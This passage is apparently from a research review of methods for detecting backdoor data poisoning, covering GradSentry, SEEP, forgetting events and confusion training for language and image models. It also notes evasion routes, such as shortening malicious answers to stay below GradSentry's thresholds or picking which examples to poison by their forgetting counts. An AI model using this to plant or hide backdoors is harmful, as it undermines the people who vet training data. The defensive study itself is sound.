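Wu and colleagues report that clean answers in the four datasets average about five tokens. An answer of that length can't score above 0.58, whatever its gradient. All the attacks keep the correct answer and add the same malicious ending of roughly a dozen tokens. The best threshold on FreebaseQA is about 0.755, which only answers of at least nine tokens can exceed. A filter that removed long answers might therefore do almost as well on these datasets.

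Zhao and colleagues report no test in which clean and poisoned answers have the same length, so this remains an inference. It also assumes that the loss covers only the answer, which is common practice, but they do not say so. If the loss also covered the prompt, each example would contribute dozens of extra terms, and a dozen more answer tokens would change the entropy much less.

Several of GradSentry's results fit the length explanation. Its F1 score hardly depends on which of four very different triggers the attacker uses (99.8% to 99.9% on FreebaseQA and 70% to 73% on WebQA), and the attacks all share the added ending. The false alarms on WebQA also fit, because its training prompts ask for a list of all the correct answers, and some of these lists are probably long. FreebaseQA uses the same prompt but has few false alarms, so for the explanation to hold, its questions would need to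 have fewer correct answers.

Comparing layers provides a more specific test. In the final transformer layer, the query, attention-output and feed-forward weights affect the loss only at positions where the model predicts an answer token, so their gradients have the same limit of one rank-one term per answer token. The key and value weights process the whole prompt, so their gradients also contain terms from it. With the best possible threshold, the F1 score was between 98.9% and 99.9% for the five weight matrices that have the limit, 93% for values and 84% for keys. In a middle layer, where the prompt contributes to every gradient, F1 scores ranged from 34% to 95%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the general pattern to the late layers being closer to the output, but that doesn't explain the differences within the final layer.

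Besides length, the model's predictions and internal representations evidently affect the scores. Vicuna-7B is fine-tuned from Llama-2 and splits text into the same tokens, but its thresholds are around 0.80, compared with 0.755 for Llama-2.

High entropy can also be a sign of good data. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, measured the effective rank of gradients, which is the exponential of the same kind of entropy. In the attention layers of Qwen2.5-7B, gradients from high-quality instruction data had an average effective rank between 88 and 181, depending on the quality measure and type of weight, compared with 12 to 41 for low-quality data. They used all the singular values, so the numbers don't translate directly into GradSentry scores. But filtering out high-entropy examples could plausibly remove some of the most useful ones from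 a general instruction dataset.

Other properties of the gradient also depend on length. *LESS* (2024) and *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025), which both select training data by its gradients, found that longer answers have smaller gradients. In the reasoning data studied in *DeGMatch* (2026), the gradients of longer answers were more closely aligned with the average gradient (rank correlation 0.65). To evaluate a detector for free text, poisoned answers therefore need to be compared with clean answers of similar length. Adding a harmless ending of a dozen tokens to some clean answers would be a simple way to do this.

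### An adaptive test and its limits

Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how GradSentry works. To dilute the unusual part of the gradient, this attacker starts the prompt with two ordinary sentences asking for a careful and detailed response, then puts the question after them, and keeps only 50% or 70% of the correct answer before the malicious ending. GradSentry still found all the poisoned examples in every dataset, and its F1 score barely changed.

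If answer length explains the signal, this attack had little chance of succeeding. It puts the extra sentences in the prompt, which adds no terms to the output-layer gradient, and keeps the whole malicious ending. Even when a five-token answer is cut in half, the poisoned answer is about 15 tokens long with that ending and can still score close to 1.

Shortening the malicious answer would be a harder test. If the attacker replaces the correct answer with a wrong three-token name, the entropy can't exceed 0.40, so the example stays below every threshold reported for GradSentry. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) studies an even shorter answer, with poisoned examples that only teach the model to comply by answering "Sure". Zhao and colleagues describe their adaptive test as incomplete. They suggest a stronger attacker could search directly for poisoned text with low entropy, although this would be difficult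 because text can't be adjusted in tiny steps as pixels can.

### Harmful examples without a trigger or a fixed answer

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, point out that GraCeFul and GradSentry are designed for backdoors with an explicit trigger and a fixed response. Their method looks for examples whose gradients resemble those of known bad answers. It is related to Hammoudeh and Lowd's method for tracing a suspicious prediction, but works on much larger datasets. For each layer, it compresses an example's gradient to 64 numbers, which describe only the gradient's largest rank-one piece. This keeps the gradient's main direction but discards the spread of singular values that GradSentry measures. Because the method uses only the last four blocks of the network, it processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors.

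They tested it on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with the gradients of harmful answers from the fine-tuned model. When one insecure and one secure example were paired at random, the insecure example's gradient was more similar to those of the harmful answers 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model. Chance would give 50%.

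The Qwen result is too weak for a precise filter. The method also needs examples of the bad behaviour, which the researchers could get here by asking the misaligned model ordinary questions. That doesn't work with a backdoored model, so a defender who has neither the trigger nor a good guess at the malicious answer has nothing to compare the training data with.

### Finding the first few poisoned examples with SEEP

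A record of training can still be useful when it covers only three epochs, at least for models that sort text into classes. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *SEEP*, use such a record to find a few poisoned examples, called seeds, and then look for similar ones. They fine-tune BERT, a small language model, on the suspect data and compute an inverse-confidence score for each example:

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\frac{1}{1-p_e(y_i\mid x_i)},$$

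where $p_e(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability of the given label in epoch $e$, and $E$ is the number of epochs. The score grows very fast as the probability approaches 1. Take a clean example with a probability of 0.99 in all three epochs, and a poisoned one with 0.9, 0.999 and 0.9999. The clean example has the higher average probability, 0.990 against 0.966. But its inverse-confidence score is only 100, compared with 3,670 for the poisoned example. A single epoch of extreme confidence is therefore enough to reveal the poison, even if the model was slow to learn it at first.

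SEEP takes the 1% of examples with the highest scores as seeds. It adds the five nearest neighbours of each seed in the model's final internal representation, then repeats this with the new examples. It stops when the new examples are no longer in a region where the seeds are common. Almost all the seeds must be poisoned for this to work. When He and colleagues chose seeds by average probability instead, some were clean, and their neighbours were added too. Against an attack that replaces words with synonyms, the false positive rate was then 46% on film reviews and 88% on a question-answer matching task (QNLI), compared with 5.7% and 0.5% for SEEP.

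The tests covered four attacks on four datasets at a 20% poisoning rate. The average true positive rate ranged from 97.6% to 99.7% across datasets, and the average false positive rate ranged from 0.4% to 13.4%.

The training record alone was enough when the trigger was an inserted sentence. Removing the highest-scoring examples reduced the attack success rate on film reviews from 100% to 4.1%, and the complete method, SEEP, reduced it to 2.3%. With the synonym attack, using the record alone left a success rate of 95.6%, even though it removed as many examples as SEEP did. SEEP reduced the rate to 29.4%, not far above the 22.4% for a model trained on clean data, which also misclassifies some of the altered sentences. He et al. suggest that the model needs more training to connect this trigger with the target class, so many poisoned examples never reach extreme confidence. These examples are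 still close to the seeds in the model's internal representation.

When only 1% of the film reviews were poisoned, SEEP still lowered the success rate of the synonym attack from 83.9% to 26.3%. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which also starts from a small suspect sample, left it at 82.0%.

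## Forgetting events in clean and poisoned examples

SEEP uses the model's exact confidence in each epoch. A cruder record notes only whether the model classified an example correctly, and over a long training run it can show the model learning an example, losing it and learning it again. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, turned this record into a count. Let $\text{acc}_i^t$ be 1 if the model's top-scoring class for example $i$ matches its label at time $t$, and 0 otherwise. A forgetting event is a drop from 1 to 0,

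$$\text{acc}_i^{t} > \text{acc}_i^{t+1},$$

and a learning event is a rise from 0 to 1.

Suppose the record over eight epochs is 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. The model learns the example in epoch 2, forgets it in epoch 4, relearns it in epoch 5, forgets it again in epoch 6 and relearns it in epoch 8. That makes two forgetting events. The wrong answer in epoch 7 doesn't add a third, because the model had already forgotten the example.

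Toneva and colleagues call an example unforgettable if the model learns it and never gets it wrong afterwards. An example that the model never learns also has no forgetting events, so they rank it as if it had infinitely many. Otherwise, the hardest examples would be ranked alongside the easiest.

Checking every example after every weight update would take far too long, so each example is checked only when it comes up in a batch, once per epoch, using the prediction that training computes anyway. This misses any changes between checks, so the count of forgetting events is a lower bound.

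### Counts for clean and mislabelled images

Toneva and colleagues trained five networks on each of three datasets. The images that were unforgettable in all five runs made up 91.7% of MNIST (handwritten digits), 75.3% of a version of MNIST with the pixels shuffled in a fixed order, and 31.3% of CIFAR-10. The unforgettable CIFAR-10 images tend to show their subject plainly, as in a photo of a plane against a clear sky. The most forgotten ones are unusual or ambiguous.

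They then changed the labels of 20% of CIFAR-10 at random. The mislabelled images had the most forgetting events, and none of these 10,000 images was unforgettable. If the model memorises one truck as a "frog", later updates on correctly labelled trucks tend to undo this. But a high count doesn't have to mean a wrong label. When they left the labels alone and added very strong noise to the pixels of 20% of the images, the distribution of forgetting events for those images was similar to that for the mislabelled ones.

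The counts are quite reproducible. Their average correlation was 0.89 between two training runs with different random seeds, and 0.98 between the totals of two groups of five runs. The ranking of examples settled after about 75 of the 200 epochs. A small network with two convolutional layers identified much the same unforgettable images as a ResNet-18, so a defender could compute the counts on a smaller model.

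### What the count should look like for poison

| Example | Expected behaviour | Expected count |
|---|---|---|
| Easy clean image | The model learns it early and keeps it | Zero |
| Poisoned image, strong and common trigger | The model learns it early and keeps it | Zero |
| Unusual clean image | The model's answer keeps changing | High |
| Mislabelled image without a trigger | The clean data keeps overriding its label | High |
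| Dirty-label poison, weak or rare trigger | Like a mislabelled image until the model learns the trigger | High at first |

The number of forgetting events is not enough on its own to identify a poisoned example, whether it is low or high. Almost a third of clean CIFAR-10 examples have a count of zero, and high counts also occur in mislabelled and unusual images.

Data augmentation can raise the count of forgetting events even for a backdoor that the model has learned perfectly. Toneva and colleagues record the prediction on each image after any random cropping. With the common cropping described earlier, 32 of 81 crops remove a 3-by-3 corner patch completely. Suppose the model gives the attacker's label whenever part of the patch is visible and the true class whenever it isn't. The chance that it gives the attacker's label in one epoch and the true class in the next is then $\frac{49}{81}\times\frac{32}{81}$,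 or about 24%, which adds up to around 14 forgetting events over 60 epochs. The real number would be lower if the model also memorised individual images. A defender can avoid the problem by recording predictions on uncropped images.

### Counts for poisoned images

*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2022) counted forgetting events for poisoned CIFAR-10 images while training a VGG-16, an older type of image classifier, for 60 epochs. The trigger was a faint blended pattern that makes up 15% of the picture, and there was one poisoned image for every 20 clean ones. Of the poisoned images, 66.1% had no forgetting events, 17.0% had one and 16.9% had at least two. A follow-up, *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023), repeated the measurement with a smaller network, VGG-13. Averaged over five runs, about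 62% of the poisoned images had no forgetting events.

Poison is therefore more likely than clean data to be unforgettable, but the difference is too small for a useful filter. With 2,500 poisoned and 50,000 clean images, a filter that flags every unforgettable image would catch about 1,650 of the poisoned ones. If it also flagged 31.3% of the clean images, or about 15,600, its precision would be just under 10%, compared with about 5% for picking images at random. The real precision is probably lower, because the 31.3% comes from longer training and counts only images that were unforgettable in five separate runs. The share of clean images that are unforgettable in a single run of 60 epochs is likely to be higher.

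The forgetting count is more informative when combined with a check on the label. None of the 10,000 randomly mislabelled images in the experiment by Toneva and colleagues was unforgettable, whereas about two thirds of the poisoned images were, and most of those also had a false label. If a classifier trained on trusted data classifies an image as a truck, but the image is labelled "airplane" and the model never forgets it, the model has probably learned the label from something other than the truck. Neither paper tests this combination. It would not work on clean-label poison, and in a short training run the model might never forget some ordinary labelling errors either.

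### The forgettable poison matters more

Xia and colleagues also removed poisoned images step by step and measured the attack success rate each time. With random removal, the rate fell from the start. When they removed the least forgotten images first, it barely changed until 40% were gone. It declined somewhat between 40% and 60%, although every image removed up to then was unforgettable, and dropped quickly beyond 60%, once they started removing forgettable images. In the VGG-13 follow-up, removing the least forgotten images first had almost no effect below 60%, while removing the most forgotten first weakened the attack more than random removal did.

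The small two-class model from earlier suggests a reason. Suppose the trigger adds 4 to the margin of every poisoned example, and the picture's own features subtract some amount because they contradict the label. A blurry truck might subtract 1, leaving a margin of 3. Its pull on the weights, $1-p$, is then only 0.05, so it barely strengthens the trigger any further. A clear picture of a truck might subtract 4, leaving a margin of 0 and a pull of 0.5, about ten times as much. At a margin of 0, any small change in the weights can flip the model's answer, so this example accumulates forgetting events. To fit it, the model must also make the trigger strong enough to override a clear picture, which the attack needs at test time.

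This is only a sketch, but it fits another result of the follow-up. A poisoned image's effectiveness depends on the combination of the picture and the trigger, and the same pictures are not equally effective with every trigger.

Filtering out unforgettable examples therefore removes the less effective poisoned images and leaves the more effective ones in the data. In the example with 2,500 poisoned images, about 850 would remain. In the follow-up, 500 randomly chosen poisoned images were enough for an attack success rate of 87.1% on CIFAR-10, so the attack would probably still work after filtering. An attacker can also use forgetting counts to choose which examples to poison.

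Losing the clean images that the filter removes would be a smaller problem. Toneva and colleagues removed the 30% of CIFAR-10 images that were forgotten least, and a model trained on the rest was about as accurate as before. Removing the same number at random reduced accuracy considerably. They also trained a network alternately on 5,000 unforgettable images and 5,000 forgettable ones, switching every 20 epochs. While it trained on the forgettable images, it forgot very little about the unforgettable ones. Unforgettable poison may be redundant in the same way, because the remaining poison maintains the link between the trigger and the target class.

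Zhao and Wressnegger's cumulative-entropy method also discards the examples that a model learns firmly, yet it removed all the poison when the attack used an ordinary blended trigger. It discards more of the data than a filter for unforgettable examples would, and because it ranks examples by average uncertainty, it can also remove poison that the model learned early but forgot once or twice.

### Poison rate and trigger strength

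The counts by Xia and colleagues come from one trigger at one strength. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu and colleagues varied the poison rate and the strength of a blended trigger on CIFAR-10. For clean and poisoned images separately, they computed each epoch's forgetting ratio, the share of images that the model classified correctly in that epoch and incorrectly in the next. Adding up the ratios over all epochs gives the average number of forgetting events per image, so a ratio of 2% in each of 60 epochs would mean an average of 1.2.

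The ratio for poisoned images fell as the poison rate or trigger strength increased, but it dropped below the ratio for clean images only when both were high enough. In an earlier version of the paper, Wu and colleagues wrote that a model hardly ever forgets poison once it has memorised it, without stating this condition. So, as with early loss, a defender who doesn't know the poison rate can't tell which end of the ranking to search.

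Similarly, Xia and colleagues found that when they added more poison, the number of unforgettable poisoned images grew, while the number with two or more forgetting events stayed about the same. In their main experiment, about 420 poisoned images had two or more events. If that number held steady, these images would make up 17% of 2,500 poisoned images but only 8% of 5,000. The forgetting ratio would fall even though the most effective poisoned images were still in the training set.

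To explain the forgetting ratios, Wu and colleagues measured how well the gradients within each group agree. For a single weight $w_j$, the gradient signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\text{GSNR}(w_j) = \frac{\big(\text{mean of } g_j\big)^2}{\text{variance of } g_j},$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient for that weight and the mean and variance run over the examples in the group. If three examples have gradients of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, the ratio is 37.5. With −1.0, 0.1 and 1.2, it is about 0.01, because the examples pull the weight in different directions.

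Averaged over all weights, this ratio was much higher for poison than for clean data at every poison rate and trigger strength, especially in the early epochs. The poison's gradients were also larger. Wu and colleagues reason that the poisoned images all push the model towards one class, while the clean images push it towards ten. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the poisoned images still push in the same direction, but there are too few of them to dominate the updates, so the model forgets them more easily.

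In these tests, gradient agreement distinguished poisoned from clean images more consistently than forgetting did. The comparison may overstate the difference in agreement, though, because gradients from any single clean class would presumably agree better than those from a mixture of all ten. The researchers also knew which images were poisoned, whereas a defender would need to find a group of suspect images before measuring how well their gradients agree.

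### Short fine-tuning runs

Counting forgetting events requires many epochs. Each event is a correct answer followed by a wrong one, so a record of $E$ epochs can contain at most $E/2$ events, rounded down. Five epochs, for example, allow at most two.

Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, ran into this limit with CodeBERT, a language model pre-trained on source code. They fine-tuned it to recognise vulnerable C and C++ functions, with 0.5% of the training data poisoned, and counted forgetting events for five kinds of trigger, including lines of code that never run and unusual variable or function names. The model forgot no poisoned example more than twice, and for any trigger it forgot at most 4.8% of them twice. With renamed functions as the trigger, it never forgot 96.4% of them. Each trigger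 had only about 110 poisoned examples, so 4.8% is around five examples.

Lee and colleagues attribute the low counts to short training. Fine-tuning a code model takes three to five epochs, compared with 60 in the experiment by Xia and colleagues. With one check per epoch, an example could be forgotten at most twice. The absence of often-forgotten poisoned examples is therefore no evidence of how firmly the model learned the triggers. Lee and colleagues also point out that an example may be forgotten often because it is ambiguous, not because of the trigger, so the count is an imperfect guide to an example's effect even in longer training.

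### Detectors related to forgetting

Very few poison detectors appear to use forgetting counts directly. Wu and colleagues survey the signals that detectors use, including activations, gradients, training loss and the stability of predictions across models, and do not list forgetting counts.

The closest methods keep the confidence or loss instead of reducing it to right or wrong. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) describes each example by its confidence, which is the average probability of the given label over the epochs, and its variability, which is the standard deviation of that probability. In a two-class task, the record 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 could come from probabilities that switch between 0.45 and 0.55 or between 0.05 and 0.95. Both cases have two forgetting events, but the variability is 0.05 in the first and 0.45 in the second.

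He et al. adapted the confidence measure for SEEP. SEEP trains for three epochs, so each example can have at most one forgetting event, but its inverse-confidence score can still rank examples that the model always gets right. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) computes an anomaly score from each training example's whole loss trajectory, using some known clean examples as a reference.

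A defender can also cause forgetting on purpose. In confusion training, Qi and colleagues make the model forget the clean data, so that the examples it still classifies according to their labels are mostly poison.

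## Confusion training

A defender who examines a finished model lets the attack succeed first and then looks for traces of the poison. Qi and colleagues call this the post-hoc workflow and argue that it depends too much on chance and on what the attacker does. The traces can be faint when few examples are poisoned, and an attacker can design poison that leaves few traces. They also depend on choices made for reasons other than detection, such as the model's architecture. In one comparison with the same attack, poisoned and clean images were much easier to tell apart inside a standard ResNet-18 than inside a small ResNet-20.

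Qi and colleagues propose training a model solely to separate poisoned examples from clean ones. The defender discards the model afterwards, so it doesn't have to classify anything well. Their method, confusion training, deliberately destroys what the model knows about the clean task. Local gradient ascent also changes the training rule to make poison stand out, but it still lets the model learn the clean task up to a point.

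### The formal argument

In the formal version, a detector has two parts. A characteristic function $\phi$ measures something about each example using a model with weights $\theta$, and a decision rule $\xi$ turns the measurement into "poisoned" or "clean". If $\mathcal{A}$ is ordinary training and $\tilde D$ is the suspect dataset, the best a post-hoc defender can do is

$$\tilde Q = \max_{\xi}\; \text{TPR}(\phi,\tilde\theta,\xi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{FPR}(\phi,\tilde\theta,\xi)\le\varepsilon, \qquad \tilde\theta=\mathcal{A}(\tilde D).$$

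Here $\varepsilon$ is the highest false positive rate the defender will accept. A proactive defender also chooses the training procedure $\mathcal{A}^*$:

$$Q^* = \max_{\xi,\,\mathcal{A}^*}\; \text{TPR}(\phi,\theta^*,\xi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{FPR}(\phi,\theta^*,\xi)\le\varepsilon, \qquad \theta^*=\mathcal{A}^*(\tilde D).$$

Qi and colleagues conclude that $Q^*\ge\tilde Q$, so the proactive defender never does worse than one limited to ordinary training. This is because the proactive defender can also choose ordinary training, and extra options can't lower a maximum.

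This holds only for a defender who finds the best procedure. Finding it requires comparing true positive rates, which means knowing which examples are poisoned. A real defender has to pick one procedure in advance, and it may well be worse than ordinary training. The inequality also keeps $\phi$ fixed, so it doesn't show that confusion training beats a detector that measures something else, such as SPECTRE.

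The training procedure can still matter a great deal. In confusion training, $\phi$ is the label the model predicts, and the rule flags an example if this prediction matches its given label. After ordinary training, the rule would flag nearly the whole dataset, because the model fits almost every training example.

### The algorithm step by step

The basic version works as follows:

1. Train a model on the suspect data in the ordinary way. It learns both the clean task and the backdoor.
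2. Draw a random batch from the suspect data and keep the given labels.
3. Draw a random batch from the reserved clean set.
4. Give each image in the clean batch a random label other than its true one.
5. Compute the loss on both batches and combine them:

$$\ell_{\text{ct}} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ell(\text{suspect batch}) + \frac{\lambda-1}{\lambda}\,\ell(\text{mislabelled clean batch}).$$

6. Take one gradient step on the combined loss. Repeat from step 2, for 6,000 steps in the main experiments.
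7. Flag every example in the suspect data whose given label the model still predicts.

The mislabelled images teach the model that wheels do not mean "truck" and beaks do not mean "bird". None of them contains the trigger, so they do not contradict the link between the trigger and the target class.

Other work supports the idea that a model can lose the clean task and keep the backdoor. *BaDExpert* (2023) fine-tunes a backdoored model on a few mislabelled clean images with a small learning rate. The model's accuracy collapses while the attack success rate stays high, and a defender can then use the model to recognise triggered inputs. *Expose Before You Defend* (2024) gets a similar result by raising the loss on clean images, and finds that 500 are enough for CIFAR-10. Unlike these methods, confusion training also trains on the suspect data, which presumably helps the backdoor survive thousands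 of steps.

The reserved images don't need labels. The model from step 1 is accurate on clean images, so Qi and colleagues use its predictions in place of the true labels. An occasional wrong prediction does little harm, since the predictions only determine which answer the method avoids.

### Why the labels have to be wrong and keep changing

Qi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 20, so the suspect batch has a weight of 1/20 and the mislabelled batch 19/20. If the batches are the same size, one mislabelled image counts as much as 19 suspect ones.

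Suppose, for simplicity, that trucks make up a tenth of both datasets and that the model treats all clean pictures of trucks alike. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the weighted shares of the labels that these pictures receive. "Truck" gets 5%, from the suspect data, and the other nine classes get 10.6% each, because the reserved data splits the remaining 95% equally among them.

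| Label | Weighted share, true label excluded | Weighted share, true label allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 5.0% | 14.5% |
| Each of the other nine classes | 10.6% | 9.5% |

Excluding the true label from the random labels makes "truck" the least likely answer for a truck, so the method doesn't flag clean trucks. If the random labels could include the true one, "truck" would still be slightly more likely than any other answer, and the method would flag all clean trucks.

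Qi and colleagues explain the exclusion more simply. A model that guesses at random among $C$ classes matches the given label one time in $C$, so its false positive rate on CIFAR-10 would be 10%. Training the model to avoid the right answer can lower that rate.

The labels change at every step because memorising a label doesn't help the model if the label is different the next time the image appears. With batches of 128, the model would train on each of the 2,000 reserved images about 384 times in 6,000 steps. If their labels were fixed, it could memorise them all and still recognise trucks and birds. It would then fit both the mislabelled images and the suspect data, and the method would flag everything.

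A poisoned truck labelled "bird" differs because its trigger appears only in the suspect data, nearly always with that label, so no other data counteracts its small weight of 5%. The truck's own features used to count against "bird", but the model no longer associates them with "truck".

The small two-class model from earlier shows this effect in numbers. Its clean features had a consistency of 0.8. Under confusion training with $\lambda=20$, the consistency becomes $(0.05-0.95)\times 0.8=-0.72$. At a poison rate of 0.2%, the first steps now look like this:

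| Training | First-step change in margin, clean | First-step change in margin, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.040 | −0.036 |
| Confusion training | −0.036 | +0.036 |

Confusion training reverses the order even at this low poison rate, but the trigger contributes only 0.0002 to the poisoned example's gain. The rest comes from the truck's own features, which now predict the false label. A mislabelled truck without a trigger would gain almost as much, so with two classes the method can flag ordinary labelling errors as poison. With ten classes the problem is smaller, because the wrong labels are spread over nine classes and only one matches the error.

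The small model also starts with all weights at zero, whereas confusion training starts from a model that already contains the backdoor. Qi and colleagues found that starting from a backdoored model makes the training more stable. Such a model connects the trigger strongly to the target class before the confusion begins.

### Repeating the process to concentrate the poison

Qi and colleagues run six rounds. After each of the first five, they rank the whole dataset by loss under the current model and keep a smaller share of low-loss examples as the suspect data for the next round. They compare this to distillation. Each round starts by training a new model on the reduced data, which has a higher poison rate and fewer clean examples.

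For CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images, and assuming that every one of them stays in, the rounds would go as follows:

| Round | Suspect images used for training | Share that is poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 25,000 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 15% |
| 6 | 500 | 30% |

Each ranking covers the full dataset, so a poisoned image that drops out can return later. The method also applies the last model to every original example, so it can flag an image left out of the final 500.

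Using several rounds also helps when a dataset has many classes. In the truck calculation, the right class gets a lower probability than each wrong class only if $\lambda$ is larger than the number of classes. The traffic-sign dataset GTSRB has 43 classes, so the right class would get 5% and each wrong class only 2.3%. One round would therefore flag most of the clean signs. But their loss would be about 3.0, compared with nearly zero for well-learned poison, so ranking by loss still works. By the later rounds, few clean signs remain in the suspect data to teach the model the right class.

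The procedure trains six models, but most of the datasets are small. Together they contain 1.77 times as many images as the original dataset, and the 6,000 confusion steps take little compute by comparison. On CIFAR-10, the whole procedure took 150 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 77 minutes for Spectral Signatures.

### Finding the target class

The final step flags an example only if its class also looks like a target class, which avoids false alarms in the other classes. Within each class, the method separates the examples whose label the model still predicts from the rest. It then reduces the model's internal representations of these examples to two dimensions.

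If the class contains poison, the two groups should lie in different places. The method checks this by fitting one normal distribution to the whole class and a separate one to each group. It then computes how much better the separate distributions describe the data:

$$L = \left(\frac{\prod_{s\in S_0} N(s;\mu_0,\Sigma_0)\,\prod_{s\in S_1} N(s;\mu_1,\Sigma_1)}{\prod_{s\in S} N(s;\mu,\Sigma)}\right)^{1/|S|}.$$

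$S_1$ contains the examples whose label the model predicts, $S_0$ contains the others, and $S$ is the whole class. $N$ is the density of a normal distribution with the group's mean and covariance. The exponent turns the ratio into an average per example. The method treats the class as a target class if $L$ is above 2.

This step still depends partly on internal representations, which Qi and colleagues criticise in post-hoc detectors, although here the representations come from a model trained to separate the groups. If the method fails to identify the target class, it misses all of the poison in that class, however well the model has fitted the poison.

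### The theoretical analysis

Qi and colleagues also analyse confusion training mathematically, in a much simpler setting. There are two classes, and each input is a long list of numbers, mostly random noise. One class has a raised average in one block of $k$ positions, the other class has a raised average in a second block, and the trigger raises the average in a third. The model is linear, with far more weights than training examples, and the loss is $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin. Training uses a very small learning rate and starts from a model that already separates the poisoned dataset perfectly. All the reserved examples have flipped labels.

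Under these assumptions, the theorem states that there is some number of steps $T$ after which, with high probability,

$$\text{TPR}\ge 1-\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{FPR}\le\varepsilon$$

for an exponentially small $\varepsilon$. It doesn't tell the defender how to find $T$. The proof is a sketch, and its training rule gives all examples the same weight, so it says nothing about how to choose $\lambda$.

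The sketch follows the same logic as the small two-class model. It assumes that the correctly labelled examples and the flipped ones roughly cancel, so the falsely labelled poison determines how the model classifies the source class. The trigger's contribution can only help, so the final bound omits it. The argument would therefore apply equally well to mislabelled examples with no trigger, and it does not cover clean-label poison. Qi and colleagues present the analysis to illustrate how the method works, and say that it gives no security guarantee for deep networks.

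### Results on ordinary triggers

Qi and colleagues ran each of the main experiments three times, using a ResNet-18 and 2,000 reserved images. They tried to use the lowest poison rate at which each attack still worked well. The table shows their averages for CIFAR-10. The precision is calculated from the other numbers, and the last column gives the attack success rate of a new model trained on the cleaned data.

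| Attack | Poisoned images | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | Attack success after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 150 | 100% | 1.0% | 23% | 0.8% |
| Blend | 150 | 100% | 1.6% | 16% | 1.6% |
| Trojan | 150 | 100% | 1.8% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack | 150 | 100% | 0.7% | 30% | 0.9% |
| Dynamic | 150 | 99.8% | 1.4% | 18% | 3.7% |
| SIG | 1,000 | 100% | 0.3% | 87% | 0.1% |
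| ISSBA (a text string hidden as noise) | 1,000 | 100% | 0.7% | 74% | 0.6% |
| WaNet | 2,500 | 96.5% | 0.3% | 94% | 1.0% |

The method finds nearly all the poison, including clean-label poison and sample-specific triggers. At a poison rate of 0.3%, most of the images it flags are clean, but the retrained models were at least 92.9% accurate, less than a percentage point below models trained without a defence. Against the WaNet attack, the method missed almost 90 poisoned images, too few for the backdoor to work.

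Results on GTSRB were similar, with true positive rates of at least 99.2% for these kinds of trigger and false positive rates of at most 1.8%. Qi and colleagues also varied the poison rate on CIFAR-10 from 0.1% to 10%. Against most attacks, the true positive rate stayed near 100% across this range, with a slight drop at 0.1% for SIG and Dynamic. This consistency is a clear advantage over early-loss methods.

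ImageNet-1k, with 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, is a more realistic test. With 1% of the data poisoned, confusion training detected 99.5% of the BadNets images and 100% of the Trojan and Blend images, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. After retraining, the attacks succeeded at most 0.1% of the time, and accuracy did not fall. Qi and colleagues then used the cleaned data to train a much larger model, a vision transformer, which reached about 80.7% accuracy with no working backdoor. A defender can therefore clean a dataset with a small model before paying to train a large one.

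Qi and colleagues suggest that the false positive rate is so low because a large and difficult dataset is harder to memorise during confusion training. The step that picks out target classes may be just as important. Each class contains about 0.1% of the photographs, so if the method picks out only one class, its false positive rate can't be much above 0.1%, even if it flags every photograph in that class.

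The method also works on data other than images. Ember is a malware dataset in which each of 600,000 training examples is a list of measurements taken from a Windows program. Qi and colleagues tested two attacks that each poisoned 1% of it. The first could change any measurement, while the second could change only those that an attacker could alter in a real program. Confusion training found 99.9% of the poisoned examples in the first attack and 99.8% in the second, and attack success fell from 84.0% and 62.1% to zero. In both cases, it wrongly flagged 3.0% of the clean examples, or nearly 18,000 programs.

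Ember has only two classes, "malicious" and "benign", so each program has only one possible wrong label and redrawing it changes nothing. The model could in principle memorise the flipped labels. The good results suggest that redrawing the labels isn't always essential, though the fixed labels may be one reason why there were more false alarms on Ember than on images.

### Sensitivity to the model and the clean set

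How well confusion training works depends on the type of network. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 gave stable results, with most true positive rates close to 100% and false positive rates below 5%. Results with VGG16 and DenseNet121 varied widely, and the method often failed, even though Qi and colleagues had tuned the settings for each network. They think the method needs a network that is easy to train, and that these two are harder to train because VGG16 has no shortcut connections between layers and DenseNet121 is very deep.

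A defender can avoid this problem by choosing ResNet-18, since the model is only used to clean the data. The problem is harder to avoid on a new kind of data for which nobody knows a suitable network. A defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't tell that the method has failed, unless they plant some poisoned examples of their own as a test.

The number of reserved images mainly affects the false positive rate. With 250 images instead of 2,000, confusion training still found at least 95.6% of the poison from each attack in the table above, but the false positive rate rose to between 2.0% and 19.3%. It reached 21.4% for an attack designed to evade detectors. A smaller clean set is less representative of the clean data, so the model keeps some of its normal knowledge and still fits many clean images.

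For Blend, a rate of 19.3% means discarding about 9,600 clean images to remove 150 poisoned ones. The retrained model was still 91.9% accurate. Losing this share of clean images would be more serious in a small dataset, or in one where rare examples matter.

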